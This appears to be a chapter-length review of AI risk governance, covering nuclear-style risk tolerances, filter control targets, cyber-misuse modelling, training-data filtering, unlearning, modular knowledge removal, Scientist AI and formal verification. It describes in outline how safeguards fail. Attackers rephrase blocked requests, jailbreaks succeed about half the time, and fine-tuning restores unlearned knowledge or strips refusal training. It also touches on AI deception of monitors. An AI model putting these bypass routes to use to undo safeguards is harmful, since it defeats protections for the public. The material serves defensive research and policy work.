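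British nuclear regulation uses two limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, who cite the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a plant's risk is 1 in 100,000. If a new valve would halve the risk for the price of a week's maintenance, the operator has to fit it. If halving the risk would mean rebuilding the plant, the operator can argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate, and the regulator decides whether to accept the argument.

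One rule in European transport regulation requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art, which avoids the need for an absolute limit. Many AI developers similarly assess "marginal risk", the difference a model makes to risk compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers compare the model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can climb even though each increase looks small. For example, ten releases that each increase risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6.

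No regulator has set a risk limit for AI like those in aviation, and when Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance in these terms either. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set limits through a democratically legitimate process, because the public bears the risk. Until that happens, they want companies to publish their own tolerances after public consultation and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

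### From a tolerance to a control target

Campos and colleagues prefer to express a tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would describe a scenario in words and cap its probability, for example at a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Capping probability also has an advantage they do not stress, which is that a government can set a separate cap for each scale of harm. Multiplication treats a 1-in-100 chance of a hundred deaths as equal to a 1-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, but a government may reasonably fear the second more.

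Engineers can't test a model directly against a risk tolerance, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into a key risk indicator and a matching control target, both of which engineers can measure. The indicator is usually a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger measures. The control target might be a cap on successful jailbreaks or the kind of thief that the security around the weights must keep out.

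Any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capability and the control target determine the third. A developer that knows its tolerance and the model's capability can work out how good the controls must be. If the controls are already as good as anyone can make them, it can instead work out the most capable model it may run. Campos and colleagues think this second case is the usual one for the gravest risks, because so few effective measures exist. They think a developer that cannot reach the control target should halt development until it can.

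Campos and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the developer must maintain security level 3, a grade on a published scale of how hard the weights are to steal, to keep the risk of causing at least $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. (The paper's wording is "below $500M", but the example only makes sense for damage of that size or more.) Nobody has shown that this score and security level correspond to this level of risk, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links remain hard to establish.

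They also suggest treating the tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among capabilities. A company that wants an excellent coding model might allocate most of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for biological risks. But risk tolerance is defined here as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, so the budget has to cover the whole industry. If ten developers each allow a 1% annual chance of the same disaster, and the chances are independent, society faces an annual chance of nearly 10%. Only a body with authority over the companies can divide the total among them.

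### Twenty groups a year

Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty capable groups a year try to misuse a model for a serious attack, and each would have a 5% chance of succeeding without controls. That gives one expected success a year (20 × 0.05). If the tolerance is 0.01 successes a year, or one per century, the controls may let through at most 1% of attempts. A filter that stops 95% leaves 0.05 successes a year, or one every twenty years, which is five times the limit. The developer needs a filter that stops at least 99%, or a second layer that stops at least 80% of what the first one misses.

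The developer could also keep the filter and change the model. With 5% of attempts getting through, the developer would meet the tolerance only if the model gave each group at most a 1% chance of success (20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01). If the next model instead doubles each group's chance to 10%, the filter has to stop 99.5% of attempts.

The example so far assumes a known number of groups. The table shows what happens if the true number is ten times lower or higher.

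| Groups per year | Expected successes with no filter | Expected successes with the 95% filter | Share of attempts the filter must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 90% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 99.9% |

The same filter leaves either half the permitted risk or fifty times as much. A tenfold error in each group's chance of success would have the same effect, because the calculation multiplies the two. Better testing of the filter would not reduce the uncertainty, which is about the people attacking it.

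The developer must also be careful about what counts as an attempt. A group can rephrase a blocked request and try again, so a filter that catches 95% of individual requests stops fewer than 95% of groups. If each group makes ten tries, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, about 40% of the groups get through at least once. If a group needs only one answer, that means 0.4 successes a year, forty times the limit. When setting a control target, the developer therefore has to specify how persistent they assume an attacker will be.

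Demanding targets also require a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a filter lets through fewer than 1% of attempts, testers need about 300 independent attempts with no failures. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Both results hold only for attacks like the ones they tried.

### Rating AI risks in bands

Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate such numbers through probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo programme. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and combine the failure rates of the pumps, valves and switches involved. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method doesn't carry over directly to AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a capable model may find ways to cause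 harm that its designers did not include in the analysis. There are also no past cases of the worst outcomes from which to estimate their frequency.

The method keeps the step-by-step structure but replaces exact probabilities with broad bands. An assessor works through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, the assessor writes a scenario that leads from the model to a harm and breaks it into steps. A simple scenario might have three steps: the capability exists, someone misuses it, and the misuse causes harm. The assessor estimates how likely each step is if the previous ones have happened, and combines the estimates. The scenario then gets one of nine likelihood levels, from better than 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and one of six severity levels, from marginal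 harm to global catastrophe. A matrix converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

When a team makes the estimates, its members first work separately and then discuss any large differences. They need not agree, and the team keeps the highest estimate that anyone still holds after the discussion. The summary for each part of the system shows the highest risk level among its scenarios, so that a severe scenario is not averaged out by many mild ones.

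Bands are a sensible response to missing data, because an assessor who can't defend "3%" may still be able to defend "between 1% and 10%". But they are too coarse to check a precise limit. In the example of the twenty groups, the filter missed the tolerance by a factor of five, and a band that spans a factor of ten can hide a miss of that size. Taking the maximum also ignores how many scenarios there are. Ten separate scenarios at the same risk level are together about ten times as risky as one, but the summary looks the same. The method is therefore better suited to finding the worst risks than to checking whether total risk stays within a tolerance. Wisakanto and colleagues released it as a spreadsheet, still an alpha version in early user testing, and left future studies to test how consistently different assessors use it.

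### Modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI quantified the risk from AI misuse in cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The calculation for the twenty groups also multiplies the first three factors.

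For each kind of attack, they first estimated the annual damage without AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given task from Cybench or from BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked human experts about only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They asked each for about fifty estimates, all with plausible ranges, and for a second round of estimates after a group discussion. For the other scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Finally, they used a computer to draw many random values from the experts' ranges and multiply them, which gave a spread of possible annual losses for each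 scenario.

AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with no AI. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. A model able to solve even the hardest benchmark tasks raised the damage further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The fall was also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which lowered the averages.

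The estimates are very uncertain. On the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts agreed fairly well about probabilities, differing by 6% on average, but they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' final estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human estimates also varied more as the imagined AI became more capable, and a few very high values pulled their average above the middle half of the results. In the example of the twenty groups, a tenfold error changed the required filter from 99% to 99.9%. This was the only scenario for which Murray and colleagues had human estimates to compare with the simulated ones.

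Some of the inputs were also weak. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less danger from a model that could solve harder tasks. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, although phishing depends on it and had the largest estimated increase. During 2025, Cybench scores rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 60% for Claude 4.5, so a developer using the fictional threshold of Campos and colleagues would have reached it that year.

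The risk models also leave out the developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, because determined people could still jailbreak even frontier models. They note that the multiplication could include another factor, the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A control target limits this probability. Because the risk models omit it, they estimate how dangerous the AI would be without safeguards and cannot show whether a given filter is good enough. Murray and colleagues present the numbers as illustrations and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The comparisons are more useful, for example in showing defenders which stages of an attack AI seems to help most.

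### What experts think of thresholds

The doubts about estimation are widely shared. For their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In the survey, a "risk threshold" is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, so it is a risk tolerance expressed in numbers.

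| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", companies should add measures unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
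| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents wanted numerical limits to influence decisions but did not support letting them decide automatically, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable estimates. They also favoured something close to the British nuclear scheme, with two limits and an ALARP zone between them. They rejected thresholds set by governments alone, though less firmly (−0.42), and preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and the people affected (1.08). Respondents from companies were less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 against 0.70 for everyone else.

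These scores show what people active in AI policy and research thought in late 2024, and only 116 of them finished the questionnaire. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the survey had no question on whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all, which may have nudged respondents towards accepting thresholds.

### Why developers use capability thresholds

Most developers avoid the estimation problem by basing their decisions on capability thresholds. A company can test a model's capabilities in its own laboratory within weeks, before any attack has happened and without knowing how many groups would misuse the model or how often they would succeed. With a capability threshold, staff also know when to act, whereas they could argue every time about an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten.

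OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a typical example. It defines severe harm partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but sets no numerical limit on the probability of such an incident. Instead, it describes tiers of ability, such as being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier.

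A capability threshold leaves out who can use the model and how many hostile groups there are, which also affect risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that measures become harder to justify and calibrate once they are no longer tied to a concrete harm. A developer may know that a model has crossed a threshold and needs "stronger safeguards", but cannot use the threshold to decide between a filter that stops 95% and one that stops 99%.

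Companies also often leave out a safety margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. A margin allows for capabilities that tests miss, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people learn to get around. One way to provide a margin is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when this cannot be ruled out, even without direct evidence, as OpenAI says it has done.

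### Are numerical limits worth having without failure data?

The main argument against numerical limits is that, for AI, the numbers going into them are largely opinions. Aviation engineers can't observe a one-in-a-billion failure in test flights, but they can calculate its probability from parts whose failure rates they know from long experience. AI developers have no such record for the worst harms. Attackers also adapt, so even a good count of them this year may be wrong after somebody publishes a new jailbreak. A figure such as 0.01 a year can therefore look much more certain than it is. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose a low estimate, such as twenty groups of attackers instead of two hundred.

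These are good reasons not to trust a developer that reports being just under its limit, but weaker reasons for doing without a limit, because a capability threshold also involves guesswork. A company that decides a 95% filter is enough for a certain level of ability has assumed, without writing it down, how many people will attack the filter and how often they will succeed. Murray and colleagues publish their shaky numbers so that other experts can find exactly where they disagree.

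Even a rough range can sometimes settle a decision. In the example, the 95% filter meets the tolerance only if there are four groups a year or fewer (4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.01). Even if nobody knows the true number, a developer who wants to rely on this filter must argue that it is no more than four. Investigators, intelligence agencies and rival experts can test that argument, which they could not do with a bare statement that the safeguards are adequate.

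The most defensible use of numbers therefore resembles the two nuclear limits. An estimate supports release if the model meets the tolerance even on pessimistic assumptions. If the model misses the tolerance even on optimistic ones, the developer should not release it with those controls. Many cases will fall in between, where the estimate does not settle whether to release. The developer should then add whatever protection is reasonably practicable, restrict access while it learns more about real attempts, or both. Someone other than the developer should check the range, because the survey respondents strongly expected companies to play risks down. This approach is demanding for the developer. On the pessimistic assumption of two hundred groups, the filter has to stop 99.9% of attempts, and if no available filter does, the developer has to release a less capable model or give fewer people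 access.

Some risks do not fit this kind of calculation. Ziosi and colleagues point out that harms such as discrimination are difficult to express as clear estimates, and that loss of control over a model has no relevant historical data. Loss of control also has no obvious equivalent of the twenty groups, because the model itself would be making the attempts, and its copies might all behave the same way. A regulator could still cap the probability of a described scenario, but a developer could not yet show by calculation that the probability was below the cap. For now, capability thresholds with wide safety margins suit these risks better, because they do not imply a precision that developers lack.

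## Building safety into the model during training

In the example of the twenty groups, a developer could keep a filter that stops 95% of attempts if the model gave each group no more than a 1% chance of success. Training is the developer's main opportunity to lower that chance. The developer chooses what to leave out of the data, which behaviour to reward and what to remove from the finished model. It can also build a model that is less general or less able to act on its own. The effects of these choices are in the weights, so they still protect people if the model is stolen or its weights are released, as long as nobody can easily train them away.

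### Leaving knowledge out of the data

To filter training data, a developer labels the documents, removes the hazardous ones and trains a model on the rest. The developer then tests whether the model lacks the hazardous knowledge but has kept the knowledge it should have. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe each step in unusual detail. They wanted a language model without the biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. As a proxy for that knowledge, they used fairly harmless facts from related subjects, such as virology and genetic engineering.

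Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so the screening began with a word search. Another model had extracted a list of telltale terms from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then judge the rest. The screening used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

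The developer must next decide how much harmless text to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training set.

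They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They trained one of the models on the unfiltered data as a baseline, because it is hard to tell what a filter has achieved without one. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Other researchers found that further training on these genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities, which can serve both good and harmful ends. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

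Testing whether a model lacks knowledge is hard because the answer options can give away the correct answer. On the standard multiple-choice test for hazardous biology, guessing at random scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

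Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such tampering, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times better, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that the attack was small. It used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two specialised chips. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good text to train on, since even the harmless research dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. The amount of text a real attacker would need is unknown.

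Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, after removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on useful tasks. They call this a 33% reduction because random guessing scores 25%, so the margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even without filtering, the model had little of this knowledge, and they did not test whether further training would restore what was lost.

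Of the classifiers tested, a large model following written instructions did best on labelled test documents. But when it served as a second check on the flagged documents, the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. The test documents were synthetic, which may explain why the classifier's success on them did not carry over to real web pages. Reviewers should therefore judge a filter by the model trained on the filtered data, since the classifier's own score can be misleading.

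### Filtering passages instead of documents

If a harmless document contains one dangerous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the document or keep the dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead use a classifier to mark individual tokens. They then either leave the marked tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

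The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions. They became slightly worse at biology and no worse at less related subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

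Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse. A much larger model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. Even at small scale, slightly more labelling errors by the classifier made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns somewhat less about everything else.

Outsiders know little about how thoroughly companies filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the data for an open-weight model. It also quotes Stella Biderman, who advised on *Deep Ignorance*, as saying that companies "are incredibly secretive" about filtering. Other developers have filtered less. For example, the developer of the model in the *Beam Model Technical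 Report* (2026) removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, but left detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

### Why filtering suits specialist knowledge

Filtering has worked much less well against toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After the usual safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with the toxic text included.

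O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. A laboratory technique consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents has no other way to learn them. Rudeness needs no special facts, because a model can assemble an insult from words in novels, news reports and court records. The model may also need examples of abuse to recognise what it should avoid. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence so far.

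Offensive hacking falls awkwardly in between. It takes specialist knowledge, but defenders need the same knowledge, and much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists such intertwined abilities among the unsolved problems of filtering. A developer that sells a coding model is unlikely to filter out knowledge that the model needs to code well.

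Chen and colleagues also suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers. If the distinction between knowledge and propensities is right, this might keep a model from learning how a particular monitor works. It would do less to prevent any inclination to deceive, because deception appears throughout ordinary writing.

### When someone supplies the missing information

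A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions on the biology they used as a stand-in, each given with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. The models trained on filtered data did well, so the filter had kept them from learning facts about biology without harming their ability to read.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find dangerous text with a search tool, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That is fair for a single fact in a single paper, but less reassuring for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, reconcile them and explain to a novice why an experiment failed. Much of that help comes from general reasoning, which no developer wants to filter out.

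The same weakness is useful when the developer controls access. A company could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only when a vetted researcher is using it.

Open-weight models have no such control, and O'Brien has since worried publicly that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not remain effective as models improve. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more positive and counts filtering among the strongest protections available for open-weight release, but it also advises developers not to rely on filtering alone.

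### Training the model to refuse

Most developers rely more heavily on what they teach the model after pre-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like those the raters preferred. If raters consistently prefer a refusal when someone asks how to make a weapon, the model learns to refuse. In adversarial training, testers look for inputs that get past the refusals, and the developer trains the model to refuse those as well.

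Refusal training is more flexible than filtering. A developer can change the rules without retraining the model from scratch, and a model that refuses to help a poisoner can still help a toxicologist. But refusal training depends on raters who may be inconsistent or mistaken, and on examples that cannot cover every way of wording a request. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which attackers had ten attempts each to get past a new model's safeguards. The attackers' success rate had been falling, but was still about half.

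Further training is a more serious problem, because refusal training seems to leave the underlying knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes the idea that safety training adds a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the wrapper with further training. Further training can also make a model less safe by accident. The November update reports that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

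Models trained on filtered data still need refusal training. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models told a user that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A confident wrong answer like this could harm an honest patient, so a model should learn to decline questions that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, models filtered with the placeholder method declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The experience with toxicity would suggest that a model is bad at refusing questions on a subject it was never trained on. Rathi and Radford think the task is easy because the model only has to tell unfamiliar material from familiar. But their model trained on data filtered by whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that combines data filtering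 with refusal training therefore has to test the combination.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Developers have to filter data before the most expensive stage of training, whereas unlearning is meant to fix a model that already exists. In one common method, the developer continues training the model until text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled activity inside it, while activity on other text stays the same. Circuit breaking, a related technique, redirects the activity instead of randomising it.

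On ordinary tests, this can look as good as filtering. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking slightly outperformed filtering on the multiple-choice questions. It also stopped the model from using hazardous information that a user supplied, which filtering could not do.

However, the removed abilities come back quickly. The November update by Bengio and colleagues cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. An attacker may not even need hazardous text. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models gained no further knowledge of hazardous biology. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking without noticing.

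Unlearning and filtering work better together than alone. Filtering keeps dangerous information out of the model's weights, and circuit breaking, an unlearning method, makes it harder for the model to use such information when someone supplies it. None of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

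Removal is more durable when the developer prepares for it before training. A language model learns by adjusting its weights slightly after each batch of text. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of the network for biology. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, they cancelled the adjustments to all the other weights, so only the reserved part learned. For some of the text labelled as other subjects, they switched off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero to remove what that part had learned.

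The experiment tested this method on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to the level of an ordinary model took 350 steps of further training, the same as after strict data filtering, compared with 50 steps after unlearning. The method made training on general knowledge about 5% or 6% less efficient.

Its main advantage is that it works even when some labels are missing. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish, tried to confine the Spanish to a reserved part of the network, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. Filtering would have missed these tokens, and the model would have learned from all of them. After the reserved part was removed, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from just under a million tokens. This works because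 once part of the network has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly adjusts the same part.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run produces sixteen versions of the model. A biosecurity laboratory could use a version with the virology module, while everyone else used one without it. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, with little effect on the model's performance on general text. When half the labels were missing, deleting the module worked considerably better than filtering.

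The table summarizes these experiments. Each used different subjects, attacks and measures, so figures in different rows aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Model and subject removed | Resistance to further training | Cost to useful abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" size; knowledge of weapons | Not tested | No significant drop |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters; stand-in for hazardous biology | Held for 10,000 steps | None observed |
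| Rathi and Radford | Up to 1.8 billion; medicine | With placeholders, recovery took 13 times as much text as after unlearning; with whole documents removed, 1.5 times | Slightly weaker in biology |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million; biology | 350 steps to recover, against 50 after unlearning | 5–6% more computation |
| Roland and colleagues | Up to 5 billion; virology and other subjects | Similar to filtering, against a small amount of text | Little loss on general text |

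Every method that kept the knowledge out of the main network beat unlearning, which is good evidence that the advantage is real. Its size is much less certain, because it ranges from 1.5 times to more than ten times and all of these models are small by 2026 standards.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. They found that the gap between the restricted model and an ordinary one widened with size, but that larger restricted models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. Capability thresholds are absolute, so a restricted frontier model could be far less capable in those subjects than its unrestricted version and still cross one. A developer therefore has to test the restricted model itself.

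The researchers measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model can help someone with a task. They did not test how well the modules survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic says it has not used the method in any of its production models and may never do so. It adds that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

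### Building a less general model

Each of these methods starts with a list of what to remove. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead has the developer specify what to keep, then tries to make the model forget everything else. A model for an insurer's claims desk could keep insurance, arithmetic and polite English, and its developer would not have to foresee every dangerous subject or every way of asking about it. But the method works on a finished model, so the record of other unlearning methods is a good reason to test whether further training restores what the model forgot.

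A narrower model is also easier to analyze for hazards, because it has an intended use. Dobbe's objection that nobody can call a general-purpose model safe without specifying the setting applies less to a model that can do only one job. The commercial drawback is that customers pay for general-purpose models because one product can do many jobs, including jobs that nobody planned for.

### Building a less autonomous model: Scientist AI

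A developer can also limit a model's tendency to act without reducing its knowledge. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals of its own and very limited means to act.

The Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories that could explain the available data and weight each by how probable it is. The other would answer questions by averaging over those theories, so its answers would be probabilities. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not that it is true. It would try to explain why people wrote what they did, whereas an ordinary language model imitates what they write, including their flattery and lies.

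One proposal is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. For example, before a coding agent runs a command, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command leads to a specified harm, and block the command if that probability exceeds a limit. The limit could reflect the developer's risk tolerance.

An old objection is that a good predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A user could ask which command is most likely to achieve a goal, run it, report the result and ask again. The proposal's defenders can reply that the user, or a program the user has written, supplies the goal in this case, so the model does not pursue hidden aims. That reply addresses loss of control better than misuse, because a Scientist AI with knowledge of virology would still need restrictions on who may use it.

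Researchers also do not know whether training can produce a powerful predictor that has no goals. Developers cannot yet inspect a large network and confirm that it has none. Predictions can influence events, for example when a forecast of a bank's collapse causes customers to withdraw their money. A system that learned to favour self-fulfilling predictions would be acting on the world. To avoid this, the proposal would train the system only to match the evidence and never reward it for the effects of its answers.

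Competition may be the hardest obstacle, since companies earn money from agents that finish tasks. The guardrail partly avoids this because it lets a company keep its agent. But the guardrail would have to be fast, cheap to run, and good at judging the plans of an agent that may be more capable than it is. The 2025 paper offered a design and a research plan, but no trained system to test. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in the same year to build one.

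### Guaranteed safe AI

Tests can show that a model behaved well on the inputs that the testers tried. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Bengio, want a guarantee that covers inputs nobody has tried. Their *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a family of approaches with three components:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
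- **A safety specification** states, in the same mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where full proof is impossible, it may give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range for differences between patients. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every patient and meal within the stated ranges, which no number of trials could show.

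The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the model leaves out kidney disease, which slows the removal of insulin from the body, a patient may die even though the proof is valid. The anti-theft device on the rental cars had the same problem. An engineer could have proved that it disabled only cars that moved with the engine off, without considering that a car on a ferry also moves with its engine off.

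Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this problem makes formal verification unworkable for the gravest risks. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with exact rules, and nobody has rules for human biology or society complete enough to prove that an action will not hurt anyone. Specifying what to prove is just as difficult. "Blood sugar above a certain level" is easy to write in mathematics, but nobody knows how to write "does not help a terrorist" that way.

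Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of complete, allowing for a wide range of possibilities, and that the system can switch to a simple backup when measurements fall outside that range. They can also check each plan or program that a neural network produces, and reject any without a proof, instead of verifying the network's billions of weights. These are good replies for pumps, power grids and other machines with known physics. They do not help much with a general-purpose assistant that talks to the public, because the harm depends on what a person does with the answer.

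In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach. One obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs. The proof for a single operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. AI models can now reduce that labour by writing machine-checkable proofs.

But a proof about ordinary software does not show how a model will behave. Proofs about ordinary software rely on exact source code and exactly defined properties, such as "this program never crashes with a memory error on inputs up to a given size". A model's weights contain no comparable description of what the model will do, and "harmless" has no comparable definition. Making proofs easier to produce therefore does not make it easier to build the world model or write the specification.

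Proofs written by AI can still be useful because a much simpler program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. People still have to confirm that the proved property is the one they need. Developers could use such proofs now for the software around a model, such as the programs that isolate an agent or control access to the weights, where a single memory error may let an attacker in.

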